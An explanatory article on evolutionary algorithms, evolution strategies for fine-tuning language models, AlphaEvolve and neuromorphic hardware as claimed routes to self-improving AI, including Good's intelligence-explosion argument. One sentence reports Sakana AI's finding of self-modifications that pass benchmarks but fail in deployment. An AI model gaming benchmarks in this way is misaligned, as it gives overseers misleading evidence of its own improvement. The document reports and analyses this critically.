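# Evolutionary algorithms and neuromorphic hardware in self-improving AI: what they contribute and what is speculative

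## What is claimed, and what counts as self-improvement?

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods that imitate natural selection. They keep a set of candidate solutions, vary them, score them and build the next round from the better ones. Neuromorphic hardware borrows features of the brain, chiefly memory placed beside computation and activity only when a signal arrives. Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send brief discrete pulses instead of the continuous values of ordinary networks. Engineers have worked on evolutionary algorithms and neuromorphic hardware for decades, and popular writing about advanced AI often presents them together as ingredients of a machine that would keep improving itself.

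A typical claim comes from an IBM explainer on artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI whose abilities exceed human intelligence. Mucci and Stryker (2023) list neuromorphic computers and evolutionary algorithms among the "building blocks" of superintelligence, along with language models, larger neural networks and AI-written code. They caution that these fields would have to develop further, and say that a superintelligence "would self-improve as it develops and learns". They give each technology a sentence or two and don't explain how either would bring about self-improvement. *What is neuromorphic computing?*, another IBM explainer, by Caballar and Stryker, repeats the building-block phrase but concedes that real-world uses of the chips are sparse.

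*Artificial Superintelligence Explained (Ultimate ASI Guide)* (Noreika, 2025), a post on a software vendor's blog, makes a stronger claim. It says that evolutionary approaches could produce systems that "continuously self-improve" without human intervention, and that neuromorphic chips would let such systems learn continuously while using little energy. The post and the two IBM pages report no experiments, and they are closer to one repeated claim than to three independent judgements, because Noreika names IBM as a source and Stryker co-wrote both IBM pages.

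Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, announced a laboratory for self-improving AI in June 2026. It presented two years of its own work, including experiments, as a move toward "autonomous, evolutionary optimization loops". It also cited biology, arguing that evolution under tight constraints produced human cognition. The company places full self-improvement in a later phase of its plan and reports problems, including "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

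### Networks, models and agents

A neural network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after another simple transformation. The network stores what it has learned in these weights.

The standard way to set the weights is backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error and adjusts it to reduce that error. For example, a unit with a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 outputs 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −18, so raising the weight will lower the error. Raising it by 0.01 times the size of the slope brings the weight to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, and the error falls to about 6.05. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over an enormous number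 of examples.

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights or more, that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop, rather than a model that runs once and returns an answer. An agent observes, acts (by running code, for instance), looks at the outcome and continues until some stopping condition is met. The scaffold is the code around the model that makes this loop possible, together with its prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Chen, Wang and Qu prefer the word "harness". Because a scaffold consists of ordinary text and code, both people and the agent can edit it. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay fixed while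 something around it changes.

### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has to find the hidden string 101101, and its only feedback is a score for how many positions each guess gets right. This score is called the fitness, and whatever assigns it (a program, a test set, another model) is called the evaluator. The algorithm starts with four random strings. In each round, it keeps the two with the highest scores and adds two new ones, each a copy of a survivor with one random bit flipped.

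| Round | Candidates, with fitness in brackets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 001001 (4), 111000 (3), 000011 (2), 010110 (1) |
| 2 | 101001 (5), 001001 (4), 111000 (3), 110000 (2) |
| 3 | 101101 (6), 101001 (5), 001001 (4), 001000 (3) |

In round 2, flipping the first bit of 001001 produced a better string, 101001. Flipping the third bit of 111000 made it worse, so selection discarded the result. In round 3, another lucky flip reached the target. The search scored eight of the 64 possible strings. Most runs would take longer, since a random flip in 101001 reaches the target only one time in six.

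Practical systems use the same loop with different parts. The candidates may be network weights, network designs or whole programs. The variation may come from random noise, from combining two parents or from a language model that rewrites code. Some systems also keep an archive of earlier candidates and breed new ones from it. Unlike backpropagation, the loop doesn't need a slope, so it can work on candidates whose scores don't have one, such as programs that either pass their tests or fail them. The drawback is that a score measures how good a candidate is but doesn't show which change would make it better.

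By round 3 the string has improved, but the rule for flipping bits, the number of survivors and the evaluator have not changed, so a search for a new target would start with no advantage over this one. An evolutionary algorithm improves its candidates, but improving the algorithm itself would require something more.

### Good's argument

The idea that each improvement to a machine might help produce the next goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in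 *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the passage with two details that retellings often omit. Good made the benefit conditional on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought its designers would have to understand human thought better. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them on their own principles. The recursive step in his argument therefore requires the ability to design better machines, but not brain-like chips or evolutionary search.

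Its weak point is "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study by economists and AI researchers, show why an explosion need not follow even if AI does help to build better AI. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, Ȧ for the rate at which A improves, and C for the capabilities of AI systems. What matters is an elasticity: if A is 1% higher, by what percentage does Ȧ rise, with human labour and computing power held constant? Two routes contribute. Existing algorithms make further ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms yield more capable AI, which then finds more algorithms. The strength of the second route is the product of its two links:

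total elasticity = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

If the total is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. At exactly 1, it grows at a constant percentage rate, and below 1 the growth rate declines as A rises. With invented values of 0.3 for the direct route and 0.8 and 0.5 for the two links, the total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7. In this example, AI contributes to its own improvement, but the growth rate still declines. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct elasticity has been well below 1. The values can also change over time. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or of the human judgement that AI cannot yet replace, could weaken a link that had been strong.

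Cunningham and his co-authors credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and complain that people use it inconsistently. Some definitions are so broad that almost any technology would qualify. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude developer Anthropic, uses a narrow definition, reserving the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an intermediate definition, in which the loop may run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. With a loop that wide, it is reasonable to ask what the "self" is, as Salvaggio (2026) does in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

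### Four degrees of self-improvement

Specifying what improves clears up much of the confusion. The four degrees below rank results by how much of the self-improvement loop they close, not by difficulty or value, so a degree 1 result can be a major scientific discovery.

| Degree | What gets better | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better solutions to outside problems | An answer, design or skill for a task other than building AI | The ability to build or improve AI |
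| 2. Better tools for building AI | Training code, network designs, chips and other inputs to AI development | The wider development process, which people still direct |
| 3. A better agent around a frozen model | The scaffold | The model's weights, and usually the procedure for changing the scaffold |
| 4. A recursive loop | The model and the method of improving it, round after round | Nothing in principle |

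A **Degree 1** claim needs a result on the outside problem that beats the best earlier one, as scored by an evaluator that the search could not exploit. Crediting evolution for the result also requires a comparison with a simpler method, such as drawing many independent samples, using the same amount of computation.

Some systems that look self-improving get better at a task without getting better at learning. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times and overtook its predecessors within days. Its weights improved enormously, but its engineers had fixed the training method, and a stronger Go player is no better at designing Go programs. The same limit applies to a neuromorphic chip that keeps adjusting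 its weights in use under a fixed learning rule.

**Degree 2** requires separate evidence that the new tool works and that it made AI development faster or cheaper. Evidence that the tool works is much easier to get. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. People set the goal and the measure in advance, and such gains may not carry over to full-scale work. In another Anthropic experiment, agents did far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but their solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

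For the second finding, the closest thing to a direct measurement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate also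 covers AI assistance as a whole, so anyone who claims that evolutionary search or neuromorphic chips speed up AI development would have to isolate their share.

**Degree 3** requires testing the old and new scaffolds with the same model, on tasks that were not used in the search. Both scaffolds should also get the same amount of compute, since one that merely calls the model ten times as often may score higher without being better designed. A gain is more valuable if it persists when the model or the task changes.

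Even an agent that edits its own code can remain at this degree. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses one, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which revises the code that coordinates its work and then scores higher on benchmarks. The change persists, but it counts as recursive only if it also alters how the agent makes, tests or accepts later changes. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes a fixed "updater" that improves an agent from an updater that is itself revised.

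**Degree 4** therefore requires more than a rising score, since the bit-string search could also produce a score that climbs for ten rounds. A more informative experiment would apply the improvement methods from the start and from a late round to the same model, with the same computing power and human help, to see whether the later method produces larger gains. That advantage would then have to recur over several rounds, in the model's weights as well as the code around it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps, meets this description. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Nearly all the papers that Chen and his co-authors surveyed study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing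 the outcome.

The leading AI companies probably come closest to recursive self-improvement. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and each model helps build the next. But people still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic writes of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." A growing AI share of the work also doesn't by itself show that the gains from one round make the next round's gains larger.

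A degree 4 loop could be real and still fade, so Good's explosion needs further evidence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that growth in finite systems usually bends into an S-shaped curve as frictions build up, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough, provisional estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% in the near future.

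## Can evolution train the weights of large neural networks?

A degree 4 loop has to improve the model's weights as well as the code around them. A search can rewrite a prompt or a program piece by piece, but the weights are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. Experiments since 2025 have shown that evolutionary algorithms can fine-tune large models (give extra training to a model that already works), although researchers long assumed that the algorithms could not handle so many weights. The evidence for training a large model from scratch is much weaker.

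### The evolution strategy update

The experiments use an evolution strategy (ES), an evolutionary algorithm for numerical parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add a different pattern of random noise to the weights of each.
2. Run every copy on the task and score it.
3. Average the noise patterns, weighting each by its copy's score, and move the original weights a small step in the resulting direction.

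In symbols, θ is the full list of weights, ε₁ to ε_N are the noise patterns, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the noise scale. R₁ to R_N are the scores, and α is the step size:

θ ← θ + α × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nσ)

In this algorithm, every copy in the population contributes to a single new parent in proportion to how well it did. No copy survives into the next generation, unlike in the bit-string search.

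The weighted average works because it estimates the slope of the score. For a small σ, the score of a noisy copy is roughly R(θ) + σ(g · ε), where g lists the slope with respect to each weight, and g · ε is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and ε. When this score is multiplied by ε and averaged over many draws, the first term averages to 0 because positive and negative noise cancel out. The second term averages to σg because the noise on different weights is independent, so the product of the noise on two different weights averages to 0, while the square of the noise on a single weight averages to 1. Dividing by σ gives g.

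Suppose a model has one weight x and the score f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. The weight starts at x = 0, with σ = 0.5 and a mirrored pair of noise values, +1 and −1. The two copies have weights of +0.5 and −0.5 and score −6.25 and −12.25. The estimated slope is (−6.25 + 12.25) / (2 × 0.5) = 6, which matches the true slope at x = 0. With a step size of 0.1, x moves to 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76.

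Without its mirrored partner, the copy at +0.5 would give −6.25 / 0.5 = −12.5, which points away from the target. Practical versions therefore use mirrored pairs or measure each score against the population's average. The mirrored pair matches the true slope here because the score is a quadratic function. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that mirrored differences give the exact slope along the sampled direction for any such function.

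ES follows the slope of the average score across weights near the current ones. This average is smooth, so it can have a slope even where the score itself jumps or is flat.

### Billions of weights, 30 copies

With many weights, the estimate becomes very noisy because each mirrored pair measures the slope along only one random direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, with d weights, N mirrored pairs and a score that is close to linear nearby, the average squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true slope. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so with 30 pairs the error is typically about 750 times as long as the slope.

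In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of weights with a population of only 30, even though ES should fail at this by that measure. They suggest that this may be possible because fine-tuning has a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few independent directions in weight space make much difference to the task. If there were 20 such directions, the same formula would give an error of (20 + 1)/30 = 0.7 within them, which is small enough to make progress over many rounds. The error in the remaining billions of directions would still be enormous, but it would have little effect on the score.

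Later evidence fits this explanation. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems with populations of 8 to 64. After 300 updates, the model with 0.5 billion weights earned 0.035 less reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a population of 16 than with one of 64. The gap shrank to 0.005 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.003 for the one with 3 billion. Larger models should have needed larger populations if the number of weights set the difficulty.

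### ES against reinforcement learning

Developers usually do this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm uses backpropagation to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO and ES both try random variations and reinforce the successful ones, but GRPO varies the words of an answer while ES varies the weights. GRPO also has to spread the credit for a right answer over all its words, whereas ES needs only one score for each copy of the model.

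The main test by Qiu and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 200 puzzles for 500 rounds and tested them on 2,000 others. They allowed the reinforcement learning methods the same number of scored answers. ES scored higher than reinforcement learning on all seven models. It raised a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 43.8%. On the smallest model, ES led only narrowly, with 14.4% against 13.5%.

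ES had no such advantage on harder mathematics. On the MATH500 benchmark, ES raised the accuracy of a Qwen model specialised in mathematics from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on the training checkpoint. Three published reinforcement learning models built on the same family scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. ES also raised accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5% and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI from 0.2% to 29.5%, but these tests had no reinforcement learning run for comparison. The machine learning conference ICML accepted *Evolution Strategies at Scale* in 2026.

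The Countdown result has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the ES code from the original experiments but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Two models appear in both studies:

| Countdown accuracy | Study | ES | Best reinforcement learning result |
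|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The second study reports peak validation accuracy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But on the Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, while reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high in the second, so the original reinforcement learning baseline was probably weak. Qiu and his co-authors tuned some of their reinforcement learning runs but used standard default settings for their strongest baselines.

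Which method does better also depends on how much computation is used. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared ES and GRPO on a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights. After 300 rounds, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, but they estimate that it used about 11 times as much computation. After 100 rounds, with 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, ES did better on three tasks and clearly worse on the fourth, a chemistry test.

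Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of computation. On average across their benchmarks, GRPO was more accurate on a single attempt for all four models they tested. ES was better by about 1 to 3 points when each model got 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, GRPO scored 47.1% on single attempts and ES 45.9%. Over 32 attempts, ES reached 80.4% and GRPO 77.0%, which was below the 78.6% the model scored before this training. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few approaches that already work, while ES leaves more variety. That variety is useful when a proof checker, a set of software tests or something similar can pick out the correct attempt. Running ES first and GRPO second kept some of both advantages on one set of mathematics benchmarks.

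ES is therefore a workable way to fine-tune a large model, but the claim that it beats reinforcement learning rests largely on weak baselines or extra computation. In terms of self-improvement, ES is a fixed training method, like the one behind AlphaGo Zero.

### EGGROLL and training from scratch

A population of 30 is tiny compared with those in earlier ES work, but larger populations use hardware inefficiently. Each copy needs its own noise for every weight, so a graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory rather than calculating. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called EGGROLL.

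Ordinary ES draws an independent random number for each weight. EGGROLL instead draws two lists of random numbers, a and b, and multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b to fill the noise matrix. The result is a rank-1 matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Using more pairs of lists gives a higher rank and noise closer to that of ordinary ES, but a single pair was enough in most tests.

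The larger saving comes when the model runs. If W is the original weight matrix and x is the input to a layer, a noisy copy has to compute

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x)

The product Wx takes a lot of computation, but it uses the same W for every copy, so the GPU can process the whole population in one batch. Each copy's correction only requires computing a sum of products, b · x, and multiplying the list a by the result. At large population sizes, this let EGGROLL train billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES and reach up to 91% of the speed at which the hardware can run the model without training it. Although each copy's noise is restricted, the update adds up the noise of many copies, so it can still change the matrix in every direction.

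Kaya and Hashemi found that rank-1 noise, though crude, adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance of ordinary ES's slope estimate at a width of 4,096. However, the average update can differ from the slope of every possible score, and they constructed a function on which EGGROLL moves away from the best point instead of settling there. This problem disappears on quadratic functions and shrinks rapidly as the noise scale falls, so it need not cause trouble in practice. They also replaced the mirrored pairs with single copies, each measured against the average of the others. In 14 fine-tuning settings with equal training time, this version did significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. On a model with 8 billion weights, it gained 14.1 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems.

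In fine-tuning RWKV-7, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO with the same GPU and time. RWKV-7 is a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary from word to word. It needs less working memory than the Transformer, the standard design for language models, so there is more room for a large population. On Qwen Transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL for pretraining, in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict text. They designed a small recurrent network whose weights and internal signals are all 8-bit integers. They scored it in bits per byte, which measures how much information the model lacks about each next character, so lower is better. With a population of 1,048,576, EGGROLL reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation.

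Both networks were very small, with six layers and a width of 256. The evolved network had about 4.9 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the models in the fine-tuning experiments. The baseline used plain gradient descent, although developers normally train Transformers with more effective optimisers such as Adam. Since the two networks have different designs, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from ES. Even so, ES needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline.

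The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a language model in a form that backpropagation handles badly. It also shows that population size is critical, since a population of two did far worse on the same data. Sarkar and his co-authors think the method could be useful when data is scarce but computing power is plentiful, because the model learns more from the same text when the population is larger.

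### Does ES make models forget?

Low effective dimension explains why the error in most directions doesn't lower the score. But the score measures only the task being trained, and the model's other abilities depend on the same weights. If random changes accumulate in those weights, the model may suffer catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. This would be a serious defect in a system meant to keep updating itself.

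In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported that a model trained with evolution strategies (ES) lost some of its earlier ability. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. ES had changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO had left around 95% almost unchanged. The evidence for forgetting came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

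In April 2026, Hoy and colleagues explained the drift. In directions that don't affect the score, an ES update is pure noise, so the weights take a random walk. The expected squared distance from the start after T rounds is

α²Td / N

The model has 4.02 billion weights, and the ES run used a step size of 0.00075, a population of 30 and 100 rounds per task. The formula predicts that the weights will have moved a distance of 86.8 after the first task, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO moved them by 1.0. The formula has no fitted parameters, so the close match is strong evidence that nearly all the movement under ES is noise. According to the formula, fewer rounds or a larger population would reduce the drift.

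They then trained the model on four tasks in succession, with mixed effects on its other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. With 300 rounds per task, ES badly damaged what the model had learned from earlier tasks. With 100 rounds the damage was smaller, but Countdown accuracy still fell from about 75% to 65% by the end, averaged over three runs. A Llama model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and improved slightly under GRPO, though this was a single run.

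In August 2026, Ba and colleagues disputed the link between drift and forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet the models largely kept their abilities on tasks outside the training set. For all three models trained on school mathematics, the average chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on these outside tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO. They also reset the smaller weight changes in the trained models to zero. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable even with most of the changes undone, so most of the drift had contributed little to the gain.

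Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding to overfitting, which occurs when a model adapts too closely to a small set of examples. This is plausible because Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 puzzles. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their results can't rule it out. But Ba and colleagues emphasise a measure that favours ES because it gives the model many attempts, which is where ES does best. On single attempts, their largest model lost up to 1.1 points on four of five tasks outside its training. They also trained on one dataset at a time, and they acknowledge that repeated updates may preserve abilities less reliably.

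Forgetting therefore depends on the amount of training data, the number of rounds and how many tasks follow one another. Neither ES nor large changes to the weights automatically cause it. Training on one task after another gives the worst results, and it is also the situation closest to a model that continually improves itself.

### Where ES has an edge, and why backpropagation remains the standard

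ES is most useful where backpropagation fails or works badly, such as in networks that round to whole numbers, call an outside program or send discrete pulses. These operations have no usable gradient, but ES doesn't need one. This is why Sarkar and colleagues could train an integer-only network with ES, and why researchers have also tried it on spiking networks.

The other advantage of ES is that machines working together need to exchange little data. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so any machine that has the seed can recreate the noise exactly. In the scheme that Qiu and colleagues describe, machines exchange only seeds and scores, which come to a few hundred bytes per round for a population of 30. Machines that share the work of backpropagation ordinarily exchange a slope for every weight, which comes to 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two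 bytes each. ES could therefore suit training across distant data centres with slow connections. It also uses less memory on each machine, because it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

These savings rarely outweigh the information that backpropagation provides. By the estimate that Hoy and colleagues use, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward. With the computation of three forward runs, backpropagation gives the slope for every weight, while ES gets three scores. The difference is enormous in pretraining, where every word of the text supplies an exact error. It is smaller in fine-tuning on right and wrong answers, because such a reward has no slope and reinforcement learning must also estimate one by random sampling. ES competes best at that stage but has not become standard there. In January 2026, Abdi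 and colleagues described the methods then in use for adapting language models after pretraining as exclusively gradient-based, meaning they all rely on the slopes that backpropagation computes.

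## What does evolutionary search over programs find, and how much is due to evolution?

Evolution strategies can work on neural networks because a small random change to a weight usually has a small effect. But if a search changes characters in a program at random, most of the results won't run. Evolutionary program search now avoids this problem by having a large language model write the changes. The model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its edits usually produce a working program and sometimes a better one.

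Google DeepMind's FunSearch brought this method to open mathematical problems in 2023. As *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts, FunSearch evolved programs that construct large cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three in a line, and beat the best known bounds. Google DeepMind (2025) presented its successor, AlphaEvolve, as a step from single functions to entire codebases. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

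| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger ones | Leading models, which give better results |
| Model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

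### The AlphaEvolve loop

Suppose the task is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.63586. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude, for example one that places equal circles in a grid. The evaluator runs a program, checks that the circles fit, and returns the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator.
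2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its archive, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the problem statement and any advice from the user.
4. A language model replies with an edit, usually in the form of old blocks of code and the new blocks that should replace them.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the resulting program. The user can put cheap tests first, so that bad candidates never reach the expensive ones.
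6. The new program goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

The original AlphaEvolve system used two frozen models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of its own prompt by asking a model to suggest instructions, which it keeps in a separate archive.

The choice of parents in step 2 matters because a search that always picked the best program would soon fill its archive with near-copies of that program. If every small edit to the program made it worse, the search would be stuck, even if a very different design could do better. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on two older techniques for maintaining variety.

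Islands are separate populations of programs that evolve in parallel and only occasionally exchange members. If one design takes over an island, the others can still develop different designs.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features other than score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. Suppose the archive has room for two circle-packing programs, and the candidates are two short ones that score 2.60 and 2.58 and a long one that scores 2.40. Ranking by score alone would discard the long program. MAP-Elites, with one cell for short programs and one for long ones, keeps the long program and the better short one. The long program may contain an idea that leads to a higher score after a few more edits.

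### Programs that search

An evolved program can search for an answer rather than contain one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs of this kind in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

In this "search mode", each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. This makes good use of a slow and expensive language model, because one call can produce a program that then tries millions of constructions at little further cost. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early in a run, while later the best are often those that make fine adjustments to an already good construction.

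The evolved programs do much of the searching themselves, using ordinary numerical optimisation. When AlphaEvolve improves a bound, the outer evolutionary loop may have contributed only the choice of optimisation method.

Georgiev and his co-authors also used a "generalizer mode", in which a program must solve a problem at every size and its score depends on how well it does across a range of sizes. This is harder, but the resulting program can reveal a pattern that a mathematician can understand and prove.

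### The mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. It multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and a 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in a special number system or could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program to start from, and after 15 successive edits it reached the program that found the new method. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the previous best result on 14, matched it on 38 and fell short on two.

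Researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from other areas of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. The proven upper limit is 868, so the true number may be much higher.

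Georgiev and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems and also reported the failures. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. One improvement was to an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how evenly a function can spread out when combined with itself. Earlier work had put the best constant between 1.28 and 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 1.5032.

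AlphaEvolve did less well on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. Mathematicians had already proved that the inequality's best constant is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's search reached only 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints about a published construction.

The Kakeya problem over finite fields is to find the smallest set containing a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse, but it led Tao to a simpler and better one.

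Constructing a packing proves that one that good exists, but not that a better one is impossible. AlphaEvolve searches for constructions, so it can usually help with only one of the two bounds on a problem. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it excels at problems that existing mathematics could already solve, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

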